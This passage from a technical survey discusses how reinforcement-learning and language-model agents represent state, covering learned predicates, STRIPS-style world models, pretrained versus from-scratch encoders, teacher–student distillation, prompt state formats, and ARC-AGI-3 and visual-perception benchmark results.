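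A fixed definition of "left of" is also often wrong. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same platform. In Seaquest, a diver's height doesn't matter, and in Skiing, the player has to judge its position relative to flags it hasn't reached yet. GRAIL therefore replaces each predicate's written code with a small network that takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between the player and an object and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. ORBiT receives the same offsets. Because GRAIL is given them, it learns how to use relative position but doesn't have to discover that it matters.

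A network trained on reward alone could swap "left" and "right", so a language model first writes a rough version of each predicate. An extra loss penalises differences between the network and this rough version over a grid of 49 × 49 offsets, and its influence can fade as training continues. The first stage of training removes all enemies and uses only the rules, because the agent can't learn which rules are useful until it has learned what their predicates mean. The table shows average scores from that stage.

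| Where the meanings come from | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| No predicates (pixel agent) | 1,045 | 453 |
| Expert's code | 3,683 | 983 |
| Claude's code, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Reward, starting from Claude's code (GRAIL) | 3,625 | 981 |

The agent nearly matched the expert's definitions in both games. In Kangaroo, neither reward nor the language model's draft alone was enough, and performance rose as the learned meanings moved away from the draft.

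The second stage restores the enemies, freezes the learned meanings and trains the pixel policy. In Kangaroo, GRAIL had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the captive joey only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for the agent with the expert's code. In Seaquest, the agent with the expert's code scored highest but never rescued a full set of divers, while one version of GRAIL did so about once per episode. Some learned meanings were also wrong. In a few runs, "left of the ladder" was also true next to a different ladder on another platform.

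### Facts about a scene, learned from pictures

STRIPS-WM needs no object list. Its data are triples of a picture, the number of the action a robot took, and the picture afterwards. The name comes from STRIPS, a planning language from 1971 that describes a situation as a list of facts x, each true or false. An action is possible only if certain facts hold, and it produces the new list

x′ = add ∨ (x ∧ ¬del),

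which makes the facts in "add" true, makes those in "del" false and leaves the others unchanged.

A network first turns each picture into a discrete code by learning to predict the code that follows an action. The codes and recorded actions form a graph. A constraint solver then looks for facts for each code, and conditions and effects for each action, that together reproduce the recorded transitions. The solver treats an action that nobody tried in a situation as probably impossible there, but it can make exceptions with a penalty. A classifier then learns to read the facts from new pictures, and an ordinary search finds a plan between a start picture and a goal picture.

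In a test on real photographs of a dinner table, the network produced 111 codes for only 71 arrangements, because some arrangements received more than one code. The solver gave two codes the same list of facts when that list could explain the transitions from both, and ended with exactly 71 distinct lists. Merging codes in this way is the kind of state abstraction that bisimulation describes, carried out on images. Plans from the learned facts always reached the goal, while a search on the original graph succeeded in 93.5 per cent of cases. In a simulated version with 101 arrangements, success fell for longer plans, even though the model reproduced every recorded transition. Success fell much faster with plan length for systems that planned by predicting image codes.

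The learned facts are still not abstract relations. Picking up the same cup from two places counts as two numbered actions, and picking up a different cup counts as a third. Nothing in the model connects these actions, so Ajith and Chamzas's robot would need new recordings for every new object.

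## Features trained beforehand, and true state used only in training

Slot encoders and STRIPS-WM use objectives other than reward to learn objects and facts, respectively. Other methods also learn from more than reward, but without looking for objects or facts. Some train an image encoder on other data before reinforcement learning begins. Others use the simulator's true state to guide the agent only during training, so that the finished agent acts from images.

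### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

A designer with a pretrained encoder can freeze it or fine-tune it. Freezing keeps its weights fixed, so the agent has far fewer weights to learn, and noisy early rewards can't damage the features. But no later layer can recover a distinction the encoder has lost, so the recognition regret that Hüyük and colleagues measure depends only on the choice of encoder.

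Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and keeps updating them. The encoder can recover a distinction that pretraining dropped, but it can also lose useful features while the reward is still uninformative. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise that leaves a weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction BA, where B and A are narrow matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. In a base-size vision transformer, W has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, and a rank-16 correction has 2 × 768 × 16 = 24,576, about 4 per cent as many.

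### What predicted success across 240 encoders

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) trained 240 encoders and 11,520 policies to find out which properties of a frozen encoder matter. The agent is a three-jointed robot finger that has to reach a cube in a bowl-shaped arena or push it to a target. The encoders are variational autoencoders that compress each picture into ten numbers. The policies, trained with SAC, also received the finger's true joint angles and speeds, so the encoder mainly had to supply the cube's position.

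The encoders trained on pictures with eight cube colours, and the policies on only four of them. The zero-shot tests could therefore use a colour from the encoder's training that was new to the policy, or one that was new to both. The researchers also replaced the cube with a sphere and ran some of the policies on a real robot.

Nearly all the policies learned their task, so the useful comparisons are between their test results. How well an encoder reconstructed its training pictures predicted the policies' reward on colours the encoder knew, but not on colours that were new to it. Träuble and colleagues found that a proxy task was a better predictor. They trained a small network to read the cube's position and the other true factors from the frozen features, using pictures with some colours, and measured its error on pictures with other colours. This error predicted how well the policies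 coped with the same kind of change, and most of its predictive power came from the cube's position and rotation. Learning to reach the cube takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the proxy task, so a designer can compare many encoders before training any agent.

Disentanglement, in which each number in the representation describes one factor such as colour or height, correlated weakly with success on colours the encoder had been trained on. The correlation disappeared when Träuble and colleagues compared encoders from which a small network could predict the factors equally well.

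Many policies transferred better than one might expect. When a sphere in familiar colours replaced the cube, the average success score was 95 per cent. On the real robot, the researchers tested 50 policies with high proxy scores on a green or a blue cube, and about 80 per cent brought the finger within 5 centimetres of it.

The study ranks pretrained encoders against each other but doesn't include agents that learn their encoder from reward, so it can't show whether pretraining was worth doing. The task also has only one object, a cube, and one finger, and the only relation that matters is the cube's position relative to the finger or the target.

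### Images that occur close together in time

Pretraining can also group images, so that the agent receives something closer to a symbol. *Contrastive Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2024) does this without rewards, assuming that an agent usually stays in the same abstract state from one step to the next.

1. The encoder trains on recorded play. For each image i, the method picks an image j from nearby in the same recording and minimises −ln [exp(sᵢ · sⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢ · sₖ / τ)], where s is the feature vector, τ is a constant and k runs over the images in the batch. This pulls neighbouring images together and pushes the others apart.
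2. A Hopfield network, a kind of memory, stores many of these feature vectors as the columns of a matrix U. Starting from a new vector ξ, it repeats ξ ← U softmax(βUᵀξ) until ξ stops changing. Vectors that end at the same point belong to the same abstract state.
3. The number β sets how fine the grouping is. At β = 0 everything ends at the average of the stored vectors, and a large β leaves nearly every vector in a group of its own. A small extra network learns to choose β.

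They tested this in CifarEnv, a game made from ten classes of small photographs in CIFAR-100. Each class is a place where the agent sees different pictures from that class for a set number of steps (eight, for example), and then its action decides which class comes next. With the learned β, the method found as many abstract states as there are classes.

All the agents in the comparison trained with PPO. One received the raw images, a second the contrastive features from step 1, and a third the abstract states. A fourth also received the abstract states and chose among ready-made policies for moving between them. Both agents with abstract states solved all four tasks, and the one with ready-made policies did best. The second and third agents used the same pretrained encoder, so the difference in their results comes from the grouping.

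CifarEnv suits the method very well because pictures that occur together always call for the same action. The small game with two keys would not suit it, because the key colours stay the same for a whole episode and rooms with different key colours therefore never occur in one recording. Step 1 pushes these rooms apart, although a bisimulation would merge them. The method also pulls together the images just before and after a key is picked up, because they are neighbours, although the right action changes.

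### Control tasks in which pretraining added nothing

Tests on simulated robots gave less encouraging results in 2024. *DMC-VB*, by Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, introduced a dataset that records both an image and the true state at every step. In its tasks, simulated bodies walk or run, or a four-legged ant finds its way through mazes. In the walking and running tasks, the background, the body's colour and the camera position may be ordinary, varied but fixed, or changing over time.

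The policies learned by behavioural cloning, not by trial and error. In the baseline, the encoder and the policy learned together. In the other agents, an encoder first learned from one of these objectives and was then frozen:

- Inverse dynamics predicts which action led from one observation to the next.
- A forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action.
- An autoencoder rebuilds the picture.
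- DINO is an existing vision network that learned from unlabelled photographs.

None of the pretrained encoders beat the baseline. The encoder trained on inverse dynamics matched it on walking and running, but the others did worse, and in the mazes all of them did worse. Policies given the true state scored about the same as the image policies when the background was ordinary, but the gap was wide when the background and camera moved.

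Ortiz and colleagues then trained decoders to recover the picture and the true state from each encoder's features. The encoders from cloning and inverse dynamics were the worst for rebuilding the picture and the best for recovering the state, because they had dropped the background and the body's colour. The autoencoder showed the opposite pattern. Training an encoder to copy the picture accurately leads it to use its features for whatever fills the most pixels.

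Two details weaken this result. First, the encoder and the policy learned from the same million steps, so pretraining added no data. When the policy had only 20 expert recordings, pretraining the encoder on a large set of mediocre recordings raised its score, most clearly with visual distractions. Adding the mediocre recordings to the cloning data lowered the score, presumably because the policy copied bad actions. Second, DINO was at a disadvantage because it is designed for 224 × 224 pixel images and received padded 64 × 64 ones.

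Schneider, Krug and colleagues, in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that learn from reward. They put frozen encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2 and several made for robotics, into DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, both of which learn a model of their environment. A trainable linear layer followed each encoder. The ten tasks covered balancing and walking, manipulation with a robot arm, and picking up objects in a 3D world.

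In most cases, encoders that started from random weights learned at least as fast as pretrained ones, even an autoencoder pretrained on images from the task itself. Learning from scratch still gave the best results with colours, sizes or combinations of objects that were absent from training. Among the pretrained encoders, vision transformers and those trained on more varied data did better, while training with captions made little difference.

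To explain this, Schneider and colleagues measured how well the agents predicted what would happen in a pendulum task. Errors in predicting the next state hardly correlated with an encoder's success (−0.22), but errors in predicting reward did (−0.66). They suggest that pretrained features lack information about reward. This fits such tasks, where reward depends on details like the angle of a pole, which an encoder hardly needs to record precisely when it learns to match photographs with captions.

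The baseline here is also stronger than an ordinary pixel agent. DreamerV3's encoder learns by reconstructing the image and predicting rewards and future states, so it has much more to learn from than DQN's. Schneider and colleagues note that earlier studies, mostly of imitation learning or model-free agents, had found that pretrained encoders helped.

### Newer encoders

Encoders have improved since then, and Shcherba, Abel and colleagues included a recent one in a comparison from September 2026, *Estimate, Don't Imitate*. They trained policies to copy an expert from camera images in five simulated manipulation tasks. In four of them, a robot arm brings a ball to rest against its own body, pushes a cube to a position and angle, or tilts a tray, either open or with spiral walls, so that two balls reach their targets. In the fifth, a robot hand turns a cube between its fingers.

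Each policy used a ResNet-18 that started from random weights, or DINOv2 or its successor DINOv3 with LoRA. The table shows the percentage of successful trials for one of the three imitation methods, with one training run per policy.

| Task | ResNet-18 from scratch | DINOv2 with LoRA | DINOv3 with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball against the arm | 51.1 | 20.7 | 38.1 |
| Pushing a cube | 5.3 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
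| Tray with walls | 37.8 | 18.3 | 28.8 |
| Open tray | 11.2 | 2.2 | 8.6 |
| Cube in the hand | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Across the five tasks and three methods, DINOv3 beat DINOv2 in all 15 comparisons, but the small network trained from scratch beat both in 10. Newer pretraining has narrowed the difference without removing it. These results come from imitation learning with 10,000 demonstrations per task, which is a large amount of data. Ortiz and colleagues also found no benefit from pretrained features when data was plentiful. Many of the scores are so low that the ranking means little.

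In the July 2026 master's thesis *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings*, Hamm trained a policy for a simulated robot arm that receives the scene and its goal only as features from a frozen CLIP encoder. When the goal was a picture, the best run succeeded in 76 per cent of trials, about the same as an agent that worked from raw images. When the goal was a sentence, the policies succeeded in about 58 per cent, even after training on sentences. Using LoRA to fine-tune CLIP on pictures of the scene did not improve the results.

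Hamm also replaced the sentence with a list of true and false statements containing the same facts. On goals with a single fact, such as an open drawer, the list did about as well as the sentence. On goals that combined several facts, it often did much worse. At best, the policy picked up and placed an object in 8 per cent of trials with the list and 38 per cent with the sentence. It made better use of CLIP's encoding of the sentence, even though the list held everything it needed to know about the goal. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only about ten trials per task and checkpoint, and Hamm reports the best checkpoints.

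### Why the results conflict

Much depends on what information the pretraining objective allowed the encoder to discard. An encoder trained to name the main object in a photograph should give the same answer when a cup moves from left to right, so it can discard position. It can also discard count, since three keys and one key are both "key", and relations, since a cup beside a plate and a cup on a plate involve the same objects. Hamm cites earlier findings that CLIP represents spatial relations only weakly. Träuble and colleagues' best predictor in effect measured how reliably the features give position, which the finger-reaching task requires.

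In CifarEnv, by contrast, the agent only needs to know the picture's class, so features that ignore position lose nothing it needs. The motion-based front end for Procgen also suits some tasks better than others, because it helped agents find objects but dropped the colours that Leaper depends on.

The benefit of pretraining also depends on the amount of data and on the rest of the agent. Pretraining helped Ortiz and colleagues' policies when they were trained on 20 expert recordings, but not when they were trained on the full set. An encoder that already learns by predicting images and future states has less to gain from pretraining than one that learns from reward alone.

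Most of these tests can't settle whether pretraining helps with abstract relations, because they mainly require an agent to control one familiar body or move a familiar object to a target. The same/different experiments are more relevant. Puebla and Bowers's CLIP network beat an ordinary ResNet-50 at comparing pairs of pairs, which is some evidence that pretraining on varied pictures helps with relations, though the task had no actions or rewards.

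A test modelled on Träuble and colleagues' proxy task could fill the gap with little computation. A researcher could freeze an encoder, train a small network on its features to decide which key fits the door, and test that network on keys and doors of unfamiliar colours and shapes. If the small network failed, an agent with the same frozen encoder would probably fail too. None of the studies above included such a test.

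### A teacher that has the true state

In simulation, the true state is available during training even if the finished agent has to work from a camera. You and colleagues gave it only to the critic when training their simulated robots. In teacher–student distillation, an agent with the state vector first learns the task by reinforcement learning, and a second network, the student, then learns to choose the same actions from images. This separates finding a good policy from learning to interpret images.

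Copying recordings of the teacher has a known weakness. The student makes small errors, which lead to situations the teacher never got into, and there it has nothing to copy. DAgger, an imitation method from 2011, avoids this by letting the student act while the teacher names the action it would have taken in each situation. The student trains on the growing collection of answers, minimising

‖π_image(o) − π_state(s)‖²,

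where o is the image and s the true state at the same moment.

*When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with reinforcement learning from images on 16 tasks. The image agent's critic also received the true state. A task counts as easy if an agent given the state vector learns it within 4 million steps, and as hard otherwise. The table shows averages over three runs.

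| Tasks | Student of a state-based teacher | Reinforcement learning from images |
|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, robot arms (success, %) | 74 | 49 |
| Adroit, robot hand (success, %) | 77 | 29 |
| DeepMind Control, balance and movement (return) | 475 | 459 |
| 8 easy tasks (score out of 100) | 67 | 68 |
| 8 hard tasks (score out of 100) | 66 | 21 |

The student scored about three times as high on the hard tasks and no higher on the easy ones. Its results varied less between runs, and training usually took less wall-clock time because the first stage needs no images. Counting the teacher's steps, it did not need clearly fewer environment steps on tasks that both methods could solve.

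The hard tasks are the most useful for explaining why pixel agents fail. The student succeeds with the same images that the failing agent saw, so the images contain the necessary information and a network can learn to act on it. The failing agent lacked a clear signal about which action was right. Mu and colleagues suspect that noisy updates during exploration keep the convolutional layers from learning useful features.

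A teacher would therefore remove the exploration problem from the small game with two keys. It would tell the student which way to go at every step, and the task would become ordinary classification. But in the same/different experiments, networks trained only on correct answers often failed to apply the relation to new shapes, and none of the 16 tasks tests whether a student would apply a relation to new shapes.

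### Keeping the teacher and estimating its input

A student must learn to see and also relearn a skill the teacher already has. Shcherba and colleagues instead freeze the teacher, which they call the expert, and train a network to estimate the parts of the state that the robot's own sensors can't measure, such as where the objects are, how fast they are moving and how far they are from the goal. The expert then acts on the estimate.

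The estimator learns from two losses. The state loss L_s is the average squared error of the estimate, with each state variable scaled by how much it normally varies. The action loss L_a is the squared difference between the expert's action given the estimate and its action given the true state. Training passes the gradient of L_a back through the frozen expert to the estimator.

For small errors e, the action loss is approximately

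L_a ≈ E[eᵀJᵀJe],

where J contains the rates at which the expert's action changes with each estimated number. Errors count only in so far as they change what the expert does. Suppose its action depends on the offset between two objects, a = k(x₂ − x₁). The action loss is then k²(e₂ − e₁)², so placing both objects two centimetres too far to the right costs nothing. The state loss would penalise it as much as moving one object two centimetres to the right and the other two to the left, which doubles as a relational error. Here the teacher's policy tells the estimator which relation matters.

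Training starts with only the state loss and gradually shifts to only the action loss. The next table shows the percentage of successful trials on the five tasks. The image column gives the best of three methods that copy the expert's actions from images, and the state column gives a policy that copies them from the true state.

| Task | Copying from images | Copying from true state | Estimator, state loss | Estimator, both losses | Expert with true state |
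|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball against the arm | 49.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Pushing a cube | 6.1 | 45.7 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Tray with walls | 36.4 | 23.6 | 90.0 | 92.7 | 96.8 |
| Open tray | 11.5 | 4.4 | 28.9 | 64.1 | 84.6 |
| Cube in the hand | 0.7 | 0.4 | 79.2 | 77.2 | 82.6 |

Estimating the state beat copying the expert's actions from images on every task. On the last task the difference was almost 80 points, and perception can't be the reason, because copying from the true state also failed. Given the true state, a plain network of up to four times the expert's size did no better than 7 per cent on that task, even with three times the training, although the expert's action is an exact function of that state.

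Some of the other gaps reflect short training. With three times as many training steps, the score for copying from the true state rose from 45.7 to 86.8 per cent on pushing a cube and from 23.6 to 83.2 per cent on the tray with walls. Shcherba and colleagues compared their method only with policies that copy a fixed set of recordings, not with DAgger, so their results don't show that estimation beats State-to-Visual DAgger.

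On a real robot arm, the estimator and the frozen expert pushed the cube to its goal in 19 of 25 trials (76 per cent), compared with 99.2 per cent in simulation. The researchers attribute most of the gap to the real cube moving differently when pushed, which better vision would not fix.

### When a teacher hurts

Imitating a teacher can fail when the teacher acts on information the student can't see. Suppose one of two doors is unlocked and the picture doesn't show which. The teacher steers left (−1) in half of the episodes and right (+1) in the other half. A student trained to minimize squared error learns to steer at the average, 0, and drives into the wall between the doors.

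The teacher also has no reason to look for information, so a student can't learn to do so by copying it. In Solbach and Tsotsos's room with two objects, a teacher with the true state would answer "same" or "different" at once. A student that copied it would also answer at once, even when it could see only one object, and would then be right half the time. Solbach and Tsotsos's best agents learned from reward to find a viewpoint that showed both objects, which this teacher would not demonstrate. An estimator has the same problem, because it can't recover information missing from its images.

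The state vector can also omit information that the image contains. In the tray tasks, the state vector holds the positions of the balls and their targets but not the shape of the tray, and copying from images beat copying from the true state on both trays. Shcherba and colleagues suggest that the visible layout helped. The longer training runs closed much of this gap, so slow learning accounted for part of it.

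How the expert is used in training also matters. When Shcherba and colleagues trained the estimator on the action loss alone, only one of three runs succeeded with the ball and the arm, and none succeeded on the other tasks. Switching abruptly from the state loss to the action loss halfway through training reduced success on both trays to 1 per cent or less, far below the rate with the state loss alone. The action loss is useful only when the estimate is already close to states the expert encountered in training. Shcherba and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an estimator and a controller did worse when they were trained separately and combined only at test time.

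For easy tasks, Mu and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning from images, because the teacher adds a training stage without any gain. The teacher also can't be trained without a simulator that provides the true state.

Reducing the teacher's influence over time is one way to limit the harm. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Oracle-Guided Masked Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Visuomotor Policies*, combine this with a pretrained encoder for a drone that flies by camera. The encoder first learns from recorded flights by filling in the features of hidden frames, and is then frozen. The policy trains with

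loss = (1 − α) × L_PPO + α × β × D(teacher ‖ student),

where D measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the teacher's, and β is a constant. The teacher receives depth images and the positions of obstacles, and the student receives colour images, its own motion and the direction and distance of the goal. As α falls during training, the reward takes over, so the student can learn behaviour that the teacher never needed. Zhang and colleagues trained the drone only in a room full of identical boxes. It then outperformed the other methods they tested in rooms with furniture or irregular barriers and in a forest, without further training.

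## Text or picture: the same choice for agents built on language models

Most of the agents described so far started with random weights, or with an encoder pretrained on images, and learned their task from rewards or demonstrations. An agent built on a large language model has already been trained on enormous amounts of text, and on pictures too if it is a vision-language model, and its weights usually stay fixed while it plays. It can use relations such as "left of" and "same colour" from the start, and it doesn't need a reward to learn that keys open doors, but it still has to find out which key is blue and where the door is. For these agents, the main question is whether the input presents the state in a form the model can use.

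The designer makes this choice in the prompt. Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *State Design Matters*, write the prompt at step t as

xₜ = [M; φ(oₜ, ĥₜ₋₁); A],

where M is a manual for the task, A lists the available actions, and φ turns the current observation oₜ and the history ĥₜ₋₁ into text or pictures. The model has no other memory of the game. Changing φ while keeping the model, manual and actions fixed is the same experiment as giving one agent several observation functions.

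### One model, several descriptions

Wong and colleagues ran this experiment with eight open models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, a grid game called Messenger in which the agent carries a message past an enemy, and BabyAI, in which the agent follows instructions such as "open the door" in a small grid world. They scaled all scores from 0 to 1.

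They first replaced the full record of past moves with a running summary of at most 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), which the model wrote itself. This raised scores in Hanoi for seven of the eight models, from 0.66 to 1.00 for the largest model. In Hanoi, the current arrangement of disks is the whole state, so the record only adds length. In Messenger, the summary helped four models and hurt four, often because it left out distances or progress.

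A model can also fail with a perfect summary. When the simulator supplied the exact arrangement of disks, DeepSeek-R1-14B improved from 0.49 with its own summary to 0.57, but the smallest model fell from 0.16 to 0.

The format affected scores even when the facts were the same. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.67 in Hanoi when sentences described the pegs, 0.27 with a dictionary of lists and 0.22 with a matrix. Some models mistook the −1 that marks empty places in the matrix for a disk. The largest gain from the dictionary, 0.33 to 0.45 for DeepSeek-R1-14B, was not statistically significant.

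In Messenger, the sentences give each object's distance and direction from the agent. With raw coordinates instead, DeepSeek-R1-14B's score fell from 0.58 to 0.44, and agents often moved away from their goal, although the other models' scores barely changed. DeepSeek's drop resembles the Atari result, in which object lists helped only when they gave positions relative to the player.

Finally, Wong and colleagues added either an image of the scene or a map that the model draws in text characters. The next table shows the scores of Qwen3-VL-32B, the largest vision-language model in the study.

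| Task | Text | Text and image | Text and own map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Go to an object | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open a door | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Pick up one object, then go to another | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Put one object next to another | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Across the 28 combinations of task and vision-language model, the image raised the score in 11 and lowered it in 8, while the map raised it in 17 and lowered it in 7. Scores on the task with the most explicit relation, putting one object next to another, stayed near zero with every input.

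Qwen2.5VL-7B succeeded at picking up objects in 24 per cent of runs with text, 68 per cent when it drew its own map, and 16 per cent when the simulator supplied a correct one, so the information in the map doesn't explain the benefit. Wong and colleagues conclude that drawing the map makes the model work through the positions step by step. They also suggest that the model was unfamiliar with the layout and symbols of the simulator's map.

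The image always accompanied a text description, so the study doesn't test how well a model plays from pictures alone. The scores are also noisy. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.98 in Hanoi in one experiment and 0.65 in another with what seems to be the same prompt. All eight models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### Camera images or geometry

*Do Agentic Policies Need to Look at Every Step?* (Liu, Chen and Zheng, November 2026) used a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, to compare two ways of controlling a simulated robot arm that builds with blocks. Both agents had the same cameras, depth measurements and motor commands, and neither had access to the simulator's true positions.

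The image agent reasoned directly from the camera data. For the geometry agent, an ordinary program first turned that data into a description, though the agent could also ask for images. The program found objects by colour, used depth measurements to locate their centres, edges and faces, and labelled each part as observed, inferred or unavailable. After every action, it reported the offset from an object to its goal, e = g − p, where p is the object's position and g is the target.

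The model can also name two faces and ask how to bring them together. If the faces have centres p_a and p_b and outward directions n_a and n_b, the program returns a rotation R and a shift t with

R·n_a = −n_b and t = p_b − R·p_a.

The model then only has to decide that the bottom of the red block goes on top of the blue one, and the same instruction works wherever the blocks are.

In the first experiment, the model wrote a program to control the arm, tried it on five layouts and revised it three times. The finished program then ran on 100 new layouts without further help from the model. Liu and colleagues repeated this process for five separate series of revisions. In the second experiment, the model chose each action itself during a single attempt of up to 200 seconds, on 50 layouts per task. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

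| Task | Images | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| *Model writes a program* | | |
| Bridge with a cylinder on top | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Stack of three cubes | 70.8 | 81.4 |
| Ring over a peg | 0.0 | 38.0 |
| *Model chooses each action* | | |
| Tower on a bridge | 24 | 56 |
| Moving a tower | 30 | 84 |
| Ring over a peg | 98 | 100 |

When the model chose each action, images did as well as geometry on one task, placing the ring, although the image agent took 116 seconds on average against 77. The image agent could not do the same task when it had to write a program, probably because a model choosing each action can look again after a move and correct it, whereas a program has to measure the ring's position by itself. A shared routine had also already lifted the ring when the model chose each action.

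On the two building tasks in the first experiment, the agents' results are closer than they appear in the table. After one revision, the image agent's programs stacked the cubes in 17 per cent of layouts, and the geometry agent's did so in 57 per cent. By the third revision, the difference was smaller than the spread between series. The image agent was writing its own code to locate the blocks, so it was gradually building a geometric description too.

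The 200-second limit explains part of the gap in the second experiment, because it included the time the model spent reasoning. When moving a tower, the image agent waited 80 seconds per attempt for the model, while the geometry agent waited 32. But when building a tower on a bridge, the two agents waited nearly the same time, and the geometry agent still succeeded more than twice as often.

All the experiments ran in simulation, with plainly coloured objects of known, regular shape, which made the perception program easy to write. ORBiT's designers had a similar advantage because they could read object positions from the console's memory. Liu and colleagues list sensor noise, heavy occlusion and flexible objects as open problems.

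### Unfamiliar games on coloured grids

Unlike stacking blocks, which uses familiar concepts, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. In its first two versions, the system receives a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer how one turns into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a third version made of games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal.

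The designers tried to keep perception easy so that the difficulty would lie in reasoning. The games are turn-based and contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures. Their rules rely on general ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside versus outside, which a player must recognise in new shapes each time.

An agent scores higher for solving a game in fewer actions, and later levels count for more. If a typical good human player needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, up to 1.15. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1 per cent.

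In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, the best entry, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It passed each frame through four convolutional layers and used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the frame. These predictions are useful for searching, but the training did not require it to learn the rules of the games. People did much better. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 people played over 3,900 preview games and completed most of them.

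When the full benchmark came out in 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on hidden games with a short prompt and no tools. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reading the frames was not the obstacle. In a variant of one public game, a harness (the program around a model that manages its prompts, memory and tools) from Duke University raised the same model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. In another game, the model scored 0 with and without the harness.

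However, the Duke harness also let the model run Python code on its record of past frames, so it changed both the model's strategy and how the model accessed the grid. The result shows that the frames contain enough information, but not that the model could reliably read 4,096 cells on its own.

### Programs that model the game

StochasticGoose took in the grid as an image. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes an agent that can treat it as numbers. The agent's harness saves every frame as a text file, a picture and structured data, and loads the current grid into Python as an array of colour codes from 0 to 15. The model can look at the picture, but any code it writes works on the array, so it can check whether two cells have the same colour by comparing two integers.

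The agent can use this code to write a model of the game, with four functions:

1. The first builds a starting state from a level's first frame.
2. The second computes how an action changes the state.
3. The third draws the frame that the state should produce, and may leave uncertain cells blank.
4. The fourth decides whether the level is won, lost or still going.

The harness replays recorded moves through the program and compares the program's predictions with the real frames. The agent can then search the program for a winning sequence of moves before trying one in the real game. STRIPS-WM also learned a model of actions from pictures, but its facts had a fixed form. Here the language model decides what the state should contain, which can include information missing from the grid. In a scrolling game, for example, two identical frames can come from different places in the level, so the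 program has to keep track of the position between moves.

In the first study, with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games, the agent scored 79.1 per cent without writing a model, 88.5 per cent when it could ask a second agent to write one, and 83.1 per cent when the harness triggered a repair after every failed prediction. Automatic repair produced much more accurate models than writing on request, but a lower score; a program can predict every frame correctly without identifying the goal.

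Most of this difference has disappeared with newer models. Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with two GPT-6.2 models (Astra and Sol), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Every version of the agent averaged at least 98.68 per cent, including the version that writes no model of the game. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 100 per cent for about $31 of computation. Less than four months earlier, Claude Opus 5 had cost about $2,986. The GPT-6.2 models still took fewer moves with a program.

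These scores come only from the public games. The ARC Prize Foundation excludes those from its official ranking because they are easier than the hidden ones and developers can tune their systems to them. The 0.5 per cent score on hidden games predates all four newer models. Neither figure measures how well the models of December 2026 play games they could not have seen before.

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, found that agents can fail to use information already in the prompt. An agent with general instructions scored lower than one with a harness designed for the benchmark, although the specialised harness contained no extra rules or solutions. Both had been told how to restart after losing. When Rodionov moved the restart step into a script, the general agent recovered about 34 to 60 per cent of the difference. The experiments did not hold computation fixed,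 so extra computation may have contributed to the gains.

### Where strong models misread pictures

ARC-AGI-3 gives agents an exact grid, but ordinary pictures don't come with one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

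The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get all four variants right four times in a row, they averaged 86 per cent. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers. The largest groups were errors about position, direction or a path in the picture (31 per cent) and counting errors (23 per cent).

More reasoning helped far less with pictures than with symbols. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on vision questions. People showed the opposite pattern from the models, doing best on vision questions and worst on mathematical ones.

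The 73 per cent figure needs some care because more than half of the questions include an image, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. One of the 18 language models sorted the errors by cause, though a second model gave nearly the same share, 72 per cent. The figure also mostly describes weaker models, since the five best produced only about 9 per cent of all failures, judging by the published accuracies. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable of them, still scored lower on vision questions (90.2 per cent) than on mathematical ones (98.3 per cent).

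*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a separate benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, provides similar evidence. It attributes 53 per cent of 8,573 failures to perception, 41 per cent to inferring things not directly visible, and only 5 per cent to abstract reasoning.

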